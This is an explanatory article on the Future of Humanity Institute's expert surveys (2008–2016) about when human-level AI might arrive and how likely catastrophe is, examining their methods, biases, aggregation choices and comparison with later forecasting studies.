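# The Future of Humanity Institute's expert surveys on AI timelines and catastrophic risk, 2008 to 2017, and how their forecasts turned out

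## The first two polls: catastrophic risks in 2008 and machine intelligence in 2011

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at Oxford University that studied humanity's future, including the chance that new technology would end it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and directed it until it closed on 16 April 2024. In a closing statement, FHI said it closed because Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had frozen the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts.

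Between 2008 and 2017, FHI researchers ran or co-wrote four surveys about when artificial intelligence would match or surpass people, and how likely AI and other dangers were to cause a catastrophe. The first two were informal polls at conferences FHI hosted, one on global catastrophic risks in 2008 and one on machine intelligence in 2011.

*Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history of the institute by the researcher who wrote up both polls with Bostrom, describes two ways to estimate how far off human-level AI was. One was to project the growth of computing power, as Bostrom had done in a 1997 paper predicting that enough computing power for human-level AI would become available between 2004 and 2024. The hardware trend was fairly regular, but the estimate depended on how much computation the brain was assumed to perform, and better algorithms could make the estimate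 wrong. The other way was to ask experts. Nobody had ever built human-level AI and no technology had ever wiped out humanity, so there was no track record for picking reliable forecasters and no accepted model to use instead. Sandberg thinks the main finding of FHI's AI surveys was that experts hardly agree. He sees good reason to doubt their answers as forecasts, but considers the field's attitudes worth knowing in themselves.

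Both polls report medians. The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted, and a few extreme answers can move the mean, or average, far from it. In 2011, one person gave the year 10,000 as the date by which human-level AI would be 90% likely. In a group of about thirty, that answer alone makes the mean more than two centuries later without changing the median.

The 2011 poll asked each person for the years by which they would give AI a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of having reached human level. Someone who answers 2030, 2050 and 2100 thinks there is a 10% chance that it comes by 2030, and a 10% chance that it still has not come by 2100. The 50% date is the year by which the person thinks human-level AI is as likely as not to have arrived, which is a weaker claim than predicting that it will arrive in that year.

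Any optional poll can also suffer from non-response bias, the error that arises when people who answer think differently from those who don't. For example, a conference guest who thinks human-level AI is centuries away may see little point in filling in a form about it. A low response rate doesn't prove that this happened, but it means the bias could be large.

### The 2008 survey of catastrophic risks

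FHI held its Global Catastrophic Risk Conference in Oxford on 17–20 July 2008. The talks covered asteroids, pandemics, nuclear terrorism, nanotechnology and much else, and AI was one topic among several. An informal questionnaire went round among the participants, asking for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, published these medians:

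| Danger, before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
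| All acts of nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | not given | not given | 19% |

The two dangers with the highest median estimates of extinction risk, molecular nanotechnology and superintelligence, were both technologies that nobody had built by 2008. Molecular nanotechnology means machinery that builds things with atomic precision. The 2008 report does not define superintelligence, but the term usually means machine intelligence that greatly surpasses every human in most professions or domains.

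The eight separate extinction medians add up to about 17.6%, close to the 19% for extinction from any cause. The match may be partly luck, because medians need not add. If three respondents each give 10% to a different danger and zero to the other two, the median for every danger is zero, but the median for the total is 10%. The rows also overlap. "All wars" already contains nuclear wars, and a war fought with nanotechnology weapons would belong in two rows. Without the separate rows for nuclear wars and nanotechnology weapons, the sum falls to 11.6%. The total also includes dangers that had no row. Respondents wrote in several of these, including totalitarian world government, climate disasters, asteroid impacts and accidents in physics research.

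In the AI row, the median estimates for a billion deaths and for extinction are both 5%, while for the biggest natural pandemic they are 5% and 0.05%. If one person had given all four numbers, that person would believe that a pandemic that killed a billion people had a one in a hundred chance of killing everyone, and that an AI disaster of that size was certain to. Respondents seem to have thought that a pandemic would probably die out first, because some people are immune, some live far from everyone else, and a pathogen can't seek them out, but that a superintelligent AI would be an opponent that could find the survivors, so nothing would naturally stop a disaster on that scale before extinction.

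This reading needs some caution, because the medians for a billion deaths and for extinction may come from different people, and people who guess in round numbers can easily give 5% for both. The question's wording also favors this reading, since asking about superintelligent AI leaves out deaths that weaker systems might cause by failing in a hospital or a power grid.

The report doesn't give the number of respondents, so it's impossible to calculate a response rate or tell how much a few more responses would shift the medians. It also leaves out blank answers, although Sandberg and Bostrom point out that some may have meant zero. Counting those as zeros could lower the medians considerably. If ten people out of forty had left the AI row empty and meant zero, the true median would lie about a third of the way up the thirty written answers instead of halfway. The report also names two biases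 that probably affected the answers, both hard to avoid at a conference about disasters: unpacking bias, the tendency to give an outcome more probability once it has been split into named parts, and the availability heuristic, by which things seem likelier when examples come easily to mind.

### A comparison with the 2022 tournament

The extinction estimates can't be checked against events, though one of the lesser disasters in the table, a pandemic with more than a million dead, has since occurred. The estimates can be compared with those from a much more careful exercise with the same end date, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Its 169 participants were either experts in AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other fields or "superforecasters", people who had been unusually accurate on short-run political and economic questions in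 earlier contests. They forecast alone at first, then in teams of their own kind, then in mixed teams, and finally after seeing what other teams had said. Participants whose teammates rated their explanations highly won cash prizes.

Ezra Karger, who led the study, went through the main figures in an interview that Rodriguez and Harris (2024) published as *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. They stand here beside the medians from 2008:

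| Event before 2100 | Conference, 2008 | Superforecasters, 2022 | Experts, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 19% | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 5% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 1% | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| Mass death caused by AI | 5% | 2% | 12% |

In the AI and nuclear rows, the experts are specialists in that row's danger. In 2008 "mass death" meant a billion deaths, while in 2022 it meant the death of at least a tenth of the world's population, or roughly 800 million people, within five years.

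The 2008 conference guests' estimates for extinction were two to three times those of the 2022 experts and 13 to 19 times those of the superforecasters. Their estimate for mass death from AI fell between those of the two later groups. The 2008 group therefore stands out for how likely it thought a very large AI disaster was to end in extinction, not for being more alarmed about everything. The 2022 experts gave extinction a quarter of the probability they gave mass death from AI, and the superforecasters gave it about a fifth.

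None of this shows which group is right, and the tournament did little to settle the question. During it, the AI experts' median for AI extinction fell from 6% to 3% and the superforecasters' from 0.5% to 0.38%, so the experts' figure was still about eight times higher. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) concluded that four months of argument had not materially changed either side's views. They suspect that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think when no outcome will soon prove them wrong.

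Some of the tournament's short-run questions have since resolved, 38 out of 172. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Across four benchmarks, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred, and the experts 24.6%. The experts' better forecasts on AI are a weak reason to prefer their view of extinction, because the two groups were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions, and participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with how high or low they put the long-run risks.

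The tournament's most awkward result for surveys of this kind came from a side experiment with the general public. Several hundred people recruited online first gave a median chance of 2% for extinction caused by AI by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause, which fell between the superforecasters' and the experts' figures. The researchers then showed the same people a list of known probabilities, such as the lifetime chance of death by lightning (about 1 in 300,000), and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, 600,000 times lower than before, and to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause.

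The smaller numbers aren't necessarily more accurate. When the researchers took the lowest examples off the list, some people chose the lowest one that remained, which may mean that they wanted to say "very unlikely" and had no particular number in mind. As of the 2024 interview, nobody had tried the experiment on superforecasters or experts, who have more practice with probabilities and would probably change their answers less. Karger said that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". The 2008 guests did use small fractions of a percent, such as 0.03% for nuclear terrorism. But their 5% for AI is the sort of figure that fell sharply when the public saw a different form, so it isn't a reliable measurement. The order of the dangers in the 2008 table is probably more reliable than the percentages.

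### The 2011 poll on machine intelligence

By 2011 Bostrom was turning what had begun as a chapter on AI into the book *Superintelligence*, and in January of that year FHI held its first conference explicitly about AI, the Winter Intelligence conference. Participants received a one-off poll on 16 January. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports 35 completed forms, a response rate of about 41%, which means some 50 people did not answer. Because they were more than half of the group, the answers alone put no limit on where the median of the whole conference lay. If all 50 had said "never", the median would have been "never".

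The 2011 form defined human-level machine intelligence as a machine that "can substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks", including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. Respondents were asked to assume that no global catastrophe would halt progress. Later surveys use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) for AI that matches or beats people across most or all work, and each defines it a little differently. The 2011 definition covers only cognitive tasks, so a machine could meet it without being able to do physical work such as laying bricks. The machine also doesn't have to be cheaper than the people it replaces.

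| Chance of human-level AI | Earliest answer | First quartile | Median | Third quartile | Latest year given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2015 | 2020 | 2028 | 2030 | 2080 |
| 50% | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 | 2080 | 3050 |
| 90% | 2050 | 2100 | 2150 | 2250 | 10,000 |

The middle half of the answers, between the first and third quartiles, spans ten years for the 10% date and a century and a half for the 90% date. Respondents more or less agreed on when human-level AI would become 10% likely, but agreed little on when it would become 90% likely. The median dates also get further apart as the probability rises, with 22 years between the 10% and 50% dates and 100 years between the 50% and 90% dates.

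Two of the 35 respondents thought human-level AI would never come, and three more put its eventual probability between 50% and 90%, so these five had no date by which they considered it 90% likely. It is unclear from the report whether the medians include them. If they don't, the published dates are somewhat earlier than the medians for all respondents would be.

The poll then asked how good or bad the ultimate consequences would be. Respondents spread their probability over five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad/existential catastrophe". Most of the probability went to the two extremes, and many individuals put a lot on both. Respondents who gave later dates for a 10% chance of human-level AI tended to expect a more neutral outcome. This correlation was strong (0.8) and remained significant after a correction for the large number of comparisons in the study. People who thought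 AI was far off may also have expected it to be less dramatic, but the poll did not ask for reasons.

Sandberg recalls that an early manuscript of *Superintelligence*, in which Bostrom argues that such AI could be catastrophic, circulated among people at the conference. The 2011 report does not mention this. It is unknown how many respondents had read the manuscript before they filled in the form, so their answers may partly reflect Bostrom's influence.

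The respondents included six philosophers, eight people from AI and robotics and eight from other computer science and engineering. Sandberg and Bostrom found no significant differences between the groups in their answers on outcomes, on who would build human-level AI or on what kind of AI it would be. They do not list dates among the answers they compared, and with groups this small, the test could have detected only a very large difference. On a five-point scale of how much respondents had thought about the subject before the conference, the average was 3.75, close to "minor research focus". Of the 32 who answered a question about the design of the first human-level AI, 8 expected something extremely close to biology, such as a copy of a human brain in software, 12 expected a design substantially inspired by biology and 12 expected something wholly artificial.

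Participants in the 2011 poll estimated the chance that Watson, a computer IBM had built to play the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, would beat the show's human champions on 14–16 February. The median was 64.5%, with answers from 30% to 90%, and the philosophers' median was 50%. Watson won, so the group's median was on the right side of even odds, though not by much. One event tells us very little about anybody's skill, since forecasters who are right to say 64.5% will still see the other result about a third of the time. A question about a contest one month away is also very different from a question about 2050. But this was the only question in either poll that could be checked quickly, and it is a pity there were not more.

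Sandberg and Bostrom called the exercise an informal poll of an already self-selected group, with "limited reliability and validity". They cited the small number of respondents and the simple design. They also noted that some guests had come in groups and presumably shared views, so the 35 forms may represent fewer than 35 independent opinions.

They also compared their dates with an earlier poll, reported in *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), of people at AGI-09, a 2009 conference for researchers trying to build artificial general intelligence. The median 50% dates in that poll were 2030 for passing the third grade of school, 2040 for passing the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, and 2045 for scientific work worthy of a Nobel Prize. The Nobel question comes closest to the Oxford definition. Its median dates for 10%,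 50% and 90% probability were 2020, 2045 and 2100, compared with 2028, 2050 and 2150 in the Oxford poll. The two groups were therefore five years apart on the 50% date and fifty years apart on the 90% date.

*AGI-09 Survey* (2014), a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that collects AI forecasts, counts 21 respondents. Their dates moved by only a few years when they imagined $100 billion of extra funding (or $1 billion on some forms, because of a typing error). Seventeen said they were actively doing AI research, which makes them better placed than most to judge. But AI Impacts also warns that people who attend such a conference are probably selected for optimism about how soon human-level AI will come.

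Sandberg, posting as Anders3 in *When will we get our robot overlords?* (2011), was struck by how well the new poll fitted the earlier ones. But he wrote that the study "doesn't prove anything in particular" and that people who tend to answer such surveys "seem to have a fairly similar mental model". If he was right, the agreement between the Oxford and AGI-09 medians reflects the shared views of people who attend conferences on the future of AI more than it indicates when human-level AI will arrive. FHI had not yet surveyed AI researchers who did not attend such meetings.

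## Müller and Bostrom's survey of four expert groups, 2012–2013

FHI's next survey reached some of the AI researchers its conference polls had missed. Between November 2012 and May 2013, Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller sent a short online questionnaire to two groups of conference attendees and two groups of published AI researchers. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) wrote that they aimed to "gauge the perception" of the subject among experts, not to get well-founded predictions. They knew that forecasts of AI had a poor record and that people tended to place its arrival about 25 years ahead, no matter when they made the forecast.

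Müller and Bostrom also gathered results from older polls. The AI researcher Donald Michie published one in 1973, in which 67 British and American computer scientists estimated how long computers would take to show intelligence at adult human level. Müller and Bostrom report that 1% chose 10 years, 17% chose 20, 19% chose 50 and 25% chose more than 50. Those figures add up to only 62%, so they may be head counts out of the 67. Either way, most of those who answered expected human-level AI within 50 years, or by about 2022. Michie also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called it negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

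The other old poll took place in 2006 at a Dartmouth College conference for the 50th anniversary of the workshop that founded the field. The audience, which included many prominent AI researchers, voted with wireless handsets. Of 123 people, 41% said machines would never be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would take more than 50 years. The wording seems to have mattered a lot, because only 14% said never when the same audience was asked when people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought.

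### The four groups and the new term

Müller and Bostrom chose these groups:

- **PT-AI:** people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI that Müller organized in Thessaloniki in 2011. Most were theorists, and many doubted claims that progress in AI would be easy. 43 of 88 answered (49%).
- **AGI:** guests at two linked conferences in Oxford in December 2012, one on building artificial general intelligence and one on its risks. Müller and Bostrom hosted the first and organized the second. 72 of 111 answered (65%).
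- **EETN:** members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers. 26 of about 250 answered (10%).
- **TOP100:** the 100 living AI authors with the most citations, according to Microsoft Academic Search. 29 answered (29%).

The four groups together gave 170 answers to 549 invitations, a response rate of 31%. Anyone who belonged to two groups got one invitation but was counted in both, so slightly fewer than 170 people took part.

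The questionnaire asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning a machine that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Müller and Bostrom coined the term because they thought "human-level intelligence" was elusive and put some researchers off. They avoided established terms such as "artificial general intelligence" or "singularity", which would have tied the questionnaire to one camp. They also wanted a definition based on what a machine can do, to avoid defining intelligence itself.

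Müller and Bostrom later conceded that they should have explained "most". It could mean most of the professions that exist or the professions in which most people work. One anonymous respondent, whose remarks appear in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, pointed out that the answer also depends on how professions are counted, since "most" is easier to reach if "scientist" is a single profession than if every specialty is a separate one. Another respondent, Mark Bishop, distinguished between having a separate machine for each profession and having one machine that can do them all. People with the same expectations about technology could therefore have given quite different dates. The definition also differs from the one in the 2011 poll, which covered virtually all cognitive tasks, and is much weaker than the one in the 2016 survey, which required machines to do every task better and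 more cheaply than human workers.

### The results

Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. In the table below, the dates and the superintelligence figures are medians, and the figures in the last column are means.

| Group | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI | Chance of an "extremely bad" outcome |
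|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 60% | 18% |
| AGI | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 90% | 24% |
| EETN | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 55% | 6% |
| TOP100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 50% | 8% |
| All | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 75% | 18% |

The mean for the 50% date is 2081, four decades later than the median. Respondents could choose any year from 2012 to 5000, so extreme answers could only pull the mean later.

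Respondents could also tick "never". Two did so for the 10% date, seven for the 50% date and 28, or 16.5%, for the 90% date. Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of their averages. Omitting them makes little difference to the 50% date but matters for the 90% date. If the 28 answers were counted as later than any year, the median would be about 60% of the way up the list of dated answers instead of halfway, which would probably put it later than 2075.

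The overall median estimates were a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of HLMI and a 75% chance within thirty. Respondents then divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of HLMI on humanity. On average, they gave 24% to "extremely good", 28% to "on balance good", 17% to "more or less neutral", 13% to "on balance bad" and 18% to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The last two total 31%, which is rounded to "about one in three" in the paper's abstract.

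Both questions required respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point. Tom Ziemke, one of the respondents, objected that this forced people who did not believe in HLMI to describe its consequences, and that their answers would be hard to interpret. The 18% is the probability if HLMI exists. Someone who gave 18% but thought HLMI had a 50% chance of ever arriving would put the overall chance of such a catastrophe at 9%.

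### How the mix of groups shaped the headline figures

The groups disagreed far more about catastrophe than about dates. Respondents in PT-AI and AGI gave an "extremely bad" outcome an average probability of about 22%, while those in EETN and TOP100 gave it about 7%. The overall average is closer to 22% because PT-AI and AGI supplied 115 of the 170 answers.

Other ways of combining the answers on the chance of an extremely bad outcome are just as defensible. Weighting each group by its number of answers gives 17% (the published 18% may reflect a few skipped questions). Counting the four groups equally gives 14%. Weighting them by the number of people invited gives 12%, mainly because the Greek association (EETN) was the largest group and had the lowest response rate. With only EETN and TOP100 included, the combined chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome falls from about one in three to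 one in five.

The 50% date has a similar problem. Three of the four groups had medians between 2048 and 2050, yet the overall median is 2040, the same as the AGI group's, which supplied 42% of the answers. Round numbers probably add to the effect, because if many people answer either 2040 or 2050, a handful of respondents joining or leaving can move the median by a decade. The overall 75% for superintelligence within thirty years is also high largely because of the AGI group's 90%, since no other group's median was above 60%.

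Müller and Bostrom call PT-AI and AGI the "theoretical" groups and EETN and TOP100 the "technical" ones. The "theoretical" label doesn't fit AGI well, since by their own account the vast majority of its members did technical work. The clear similarity between PT-AI and AGI is that members of each had attended a conference that Müller, Bostrom or both had organized or hosted. Earlier dates for HLMI can't fully explain the groups' different risk estimates either. PT-AI's 50% date was only two years earlier than those of EETN and TOP100, but the probability it gave for an extremely bad outcome was two to three times as high.

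The AGI group was not necessarily wrong. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, notes for a 2014 online discussion of Bostrom's book, compares public predictions by AGI researchers with those by other AI researchers. The AGI researchers' predictions resembled the more optimistic half of the other researchers' predictions. People may go into AGI research because they are optimistic about it, or they may be optimistic because they know the work better. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, so an overall median mostly hides a disagreement that is visible in the group results.

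### People who did not answer

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who wrote the 1972 critique of AI *What Computers Can't Do*, was a keynote speaker at the Thessaloniki conference but refused to take part in the survey. "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire," he wrote, adding that talk of imminent superintelligence ignored the failure of all work in AI. His refusal shows how non-response could bias the results, since he would presumably have ticked "never". Müller and Bostrom had tried to prevent this by asking the TOP100 group, in their invitation, to answer "even (or especially)" if they thought the exercise was futile.

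Müller and Bostrom later picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from TOP100, and urged them by personal email to respond. Three did. The one from PT-AI gave later dates than that group's medians, including a 90% date 169 years later. The two from TOP100 gave earlier dates than their group's medians, on average 25 years earlier for the 50% date. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected HLMI later, but acknowledged that the sample was too small for confidence.

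The check is even weaker than its small size suggests. People like Dreyfus, who reject the question, are the least likely to answer a second request, so the 25 people who still did not reply may well be the ones the check most needed to reach.

### Walsh's larger survey

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, criticised the survey's sample in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017). He noted that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI experts, and that the largest group, AGI, was the most likely to respond and predicted the earliest dates. In January and February 2017, he used the same definition of HLMI to survey 200 authors from two major AI conferences, 101 robotics experts and 548 readers of a news article about a poker-playing program. Their median dates appear below beside those from the earlier survey.

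| Respondents | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, all | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Müller and Bostrom, TOP100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| Walsh, AI experts | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Walsh, robotics experts | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Walsh, news readers | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

Walsh's experts gave later dates than Müller and Bostrom's respondents, although he had thought that recent advances in deep learning might bring the dates forward. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave dates closest to those of the news readers Walsh surveyed.

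This partly supports the complaint about the AGI group. Using only the TOP100 group closes about half of the gap between the whole pool's 2040 and the 2061 given by Walsh's AI experts. It widens the gap for the 90% date, because the most-cited authors gave an earlier date than the whole pool. The design of Walsh's questionnaire may explain some of the remaining difference. His respondents first had to judge which of 70 occupations were at risk of automation, which could have reminded them how much work machines still couldn't do. They then chose from a short list of years that ended with 2100, "after 2100" and "never", so the medians of 2109 and 2118 depend on how Walsh assigned dates after 2100. He gives no response rates, so non-response bias could be as large in his survey as in the one he was trying to improve on.

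### *Superintelligence* and the dispute with Etzioni

Müller and Bostrom's figures became widely known through Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). He printed the median dates for all four groups and told readers to take them "with some grains of salt", because the samples were small and perhaps unrepresentative. He expanded HLMI as "human-level machine intelligence", a phrase the questionnaire had avoided. He disagreed with the results, finding a 10% chance that HLMI would still not exist by 2075, or even 2100, too low. But he expected superintelligence to follow HLMI sooner than the respondents did, and considered extreme outcomes, good or bad, more likely. The only conclusion he drew from the surveys, which he called weak, was that HLMI had a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century, might come much earlier or later, and deserved a closer look.

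Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI, thought Bostrom's book had frightened the public with little evidence. In March 2016 the main American AI association sent a one-question poll on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, researchers it had honored for sustained contributions to the field. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when "we" would achieve it. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 Fellows answered. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never.

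In *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*, published in *MIT Technology Review* that September, Etzioni added the last two groups together and concluded that 92.5% of respondents considered superintelligence "beyond the foreseeable horizon". He also complained that Bostrom had relied on data collected in Greece and had not given response rates or the wording of the questions. Bostrom's paper with Müller gives both. The Greek association supplied only 26 of the 170 answers, and the Thessaloniki conference had drawn speakers from abroad, including Dreyfus.

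Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale who later co-wrote the 2016 survey, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied to Etzioni in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They mainly objected that Etzioni had never asked about a threat. Müller and Bostrom had, and more than half of the TOP100 respondents gave at least a 15% chance to a bad or extremely bad outcome. (With 29 respondents, that could be as few as 15 people.) Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll but did not consider that a reason to ignore the danger. They added that the poll's results could also have supported the headline that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable.

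They also argued that the two surveys agree about timing, and the TOP100 figures support this. That group's median estimate gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. Someone with that view, asked in 2016 about superintelligence, which is harder to reach, would naturally have chosen "more than 25 years". Concern about AI also doesn't depend on early dates. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), two advocates of research on the risks wrote that they expected HLMI later than AI scientists tended to, and wanted the research to start early because it would probably take decades.

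Etzioni replied in November 2016 that they still differed on many details, and he apologized for having quoted an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. His poll did not support its headline, but it reached more senior AI researchers than the TOP100 survey had, and a quarter of them answered "never" when asked about superintelligence. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 4% had said that HLMI would never become even 50% likely. Superintelligence is a higher bar than HLMI, which may explain much of the difference, but the result is also consistent with the suspicion that people who reject the whole idea were underrepresented among the 170 respondents.

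## The 2016 survey of machine learning researchers and its repeats

The last of FHI's four surveys avoided two weaknesses of Müller and Bostrom's survey, which had mixed groups of respondents and a loose definition of HLMI. Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts ran it in May and June 2016 with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans. Grace, Dafoe and Evans also had posts at FHI, which helped fund the work.

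For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues emailed every researcher they could contact who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Of these 1,634 people, 352 replied, or 21%. That is lower than Müller and Bostrom's 31%, but researchers who thought talk of human-level AI was silly had less reason to stay away, because the email didn't reveal the survey's topic and they would learn it only after opening the survey. Grace and colleagues also paid respondents and kept the survey to about 12 minutes by giving each person a random subset of the questions.

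Grace and colleagues then looked up public information on the respondents and on 399 randomly chosen non-respondents. The non-respondents had more citations (an average of 4,528 against 2,741), had been in the field longer (11.1 years against 8.6) and included more women (10% against 5%). The researchers call these differences small, but the difference in citations is hard to call small. Still, neither citations nor seniority predicted the dates respondents gave for HLMI, so replies from more senior people would probably not have changed the dates much. The comparison can't detect a difference of opinion between respondents and non-respondents with similar careers.

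### Three definitions of the same goal

Grace and colleagues adapted their definition of HLMI from Müller and Bostrom's.

| Survey | What machines must be able to do | How well | Published 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Well enough to substitute for humans | 2050 |
| 2012–2013 | Most human professions | At least as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| 2016 | Every task | Better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 |

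The 2016 definition should give the latest dates, because machines that met it would also meet the other two. The 2011 and 2012–2013 definitions are harder to rank. The 2011 definition leaves out physical work, but it should probably still give later dates, because its "virtually all" is much stricter than the "most" of 2012–2013. The published dates fall in this order, but that is only weak evidence that respondents paid attention to the wording, since each survey also reached different people.

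Grace and colleagues told respondents to ignore any part of a task for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider whether machines could do the work, not whether anyone would use them for it.

### How 352 people became one forecast

Half of the respondents got fixed-probability questions, which asked for the years by which HLMI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half got fixed-years questions, which asked how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 40 years. The 40 should have been 50, but the form had a typing error. Either way, each person supplied three pairs of a year and a probability.

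Grace and colleagues then fitted a curve to each person's three points. They used the gamma distribution, whose cumulative curve starts at zero today and climbs towards 100%. Two numbers, called shape and scale, control how soon and how steeply it climbs. A computer chose the two numbers that made the squared gaps between the curve and the person's answers as small as possible. Finally, for each future year, they averaged the probabilities on everybody's curves. If F₁(t) is the first person's probability that HLMI arrives within t years, and there are N people, the aggregate forecast is

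F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)] / N

Suppose there are only two respondents, Ann and Ben. Ann gives HLMI a 10% chance within 3 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 66. Ben's answers are 15, 100 and 332 years. Gamma curves fit both sets of answers almost perfectly, and averaging them gives this:

| Years from now | Ann | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16% | 3% | 10% |
| 20 | 50% | 13% | 31% |
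| 41 | 76% | 25% | 50% |
| 100 | 97% | 50% | 73% |
| 232 | 100% | 80% | 90% |

Their two 50% dates average 60 years, but the average curve reaches 50% after 41 years. The early part of the curve depends mostly on Ann's forecast and the late part mostly on Ben's, so it is more spread out than Ann's and starts to climb much sooner than Ben's.

The 2016 survey's aggregate forecast gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45. But AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives 15 years as the median answer for a 10% chance. Among respondents who were instead asked how likely HLMI was within a fixed number of years, the median answer for 10 years was 1%. The aggregate's early 10% date therefore comes largely from a minority who expected HLMI very soon.

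The method also can't represent the answer "never", because every gamma curve eventually reaches 100%. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up survey, warns that this makes the far end of the curve unreliable.

People cite at least three different years as the 2016 survey's 50% date for HLMI. The aggregate forecast was 45 years, which gives 2061. The plain median of the fixed-probability answers was 40 years, which gives 2056. This figure is the closest match to the way Müller and Bostrom asked. AI Impacts reports it as 2057, perhaps counting from 2017, and Grace and colleagues also use 2057 when they compare their result with Walsh's. The five-year range comes almost entirely from the method of averaging, so anyone comparing this survey with another needs to know which figure they have.

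### What the researchers expected

Forecasts depended heavily on where respondents had studied. Those who took their first degree in Asia gave, in aggregate, a 50% chance of HLMI within 30 years, while those who took it in North America gave the same chance within 74 years. The forecasts of the two largest national groups, from China and the United States, were 48 years apart. Access to different research is an unlikely explanation, because many of the Asian graduates worked elsewhere by 2016 and all of the respondents published at the same conferences. Respondents also didn't seem to know how much they disagreed. More than half guessed that their view of HLMI's timing differed "not much" from the typical AI researcher's.

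A smaller group of respondents answered questions about the full automation of labor, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Their aggregate forecast gave it a 10% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 122 years, 77 years later than the 50% forecast for HLMI. Yet full automation should come no later than HLMI, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation.

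The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 50% chance within thirty. Müller and Bostrom's respondents had also said 10% for two years, but 75% for thirty. Grace and colleagues also described the argument for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over research and speed up technological progress more than tenfold in under five years. Half of the respondents thought the argument less than 41% likely to be broadly correct, and 29% thought it more than 60% likely.

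Respondents gave a median probability of 5% that HLMI's long-run effect on humanity would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", and 20% that it would be "extremely good". The 5% is not directly comparable with the 18% in Müller and Bostrom's survey, because the 5% is a median and the 18% is a mean. Both figures assume that HLMI will exist.

About 48% of respondents wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks, and 12% wanted less. Respondents also read a short argument by Stuart Russell that a very capable system may badly damage something people care about if its goal leaves that thing out. Seventy percent agreed that this was at least a moderately important problem, but 63% said that working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field.

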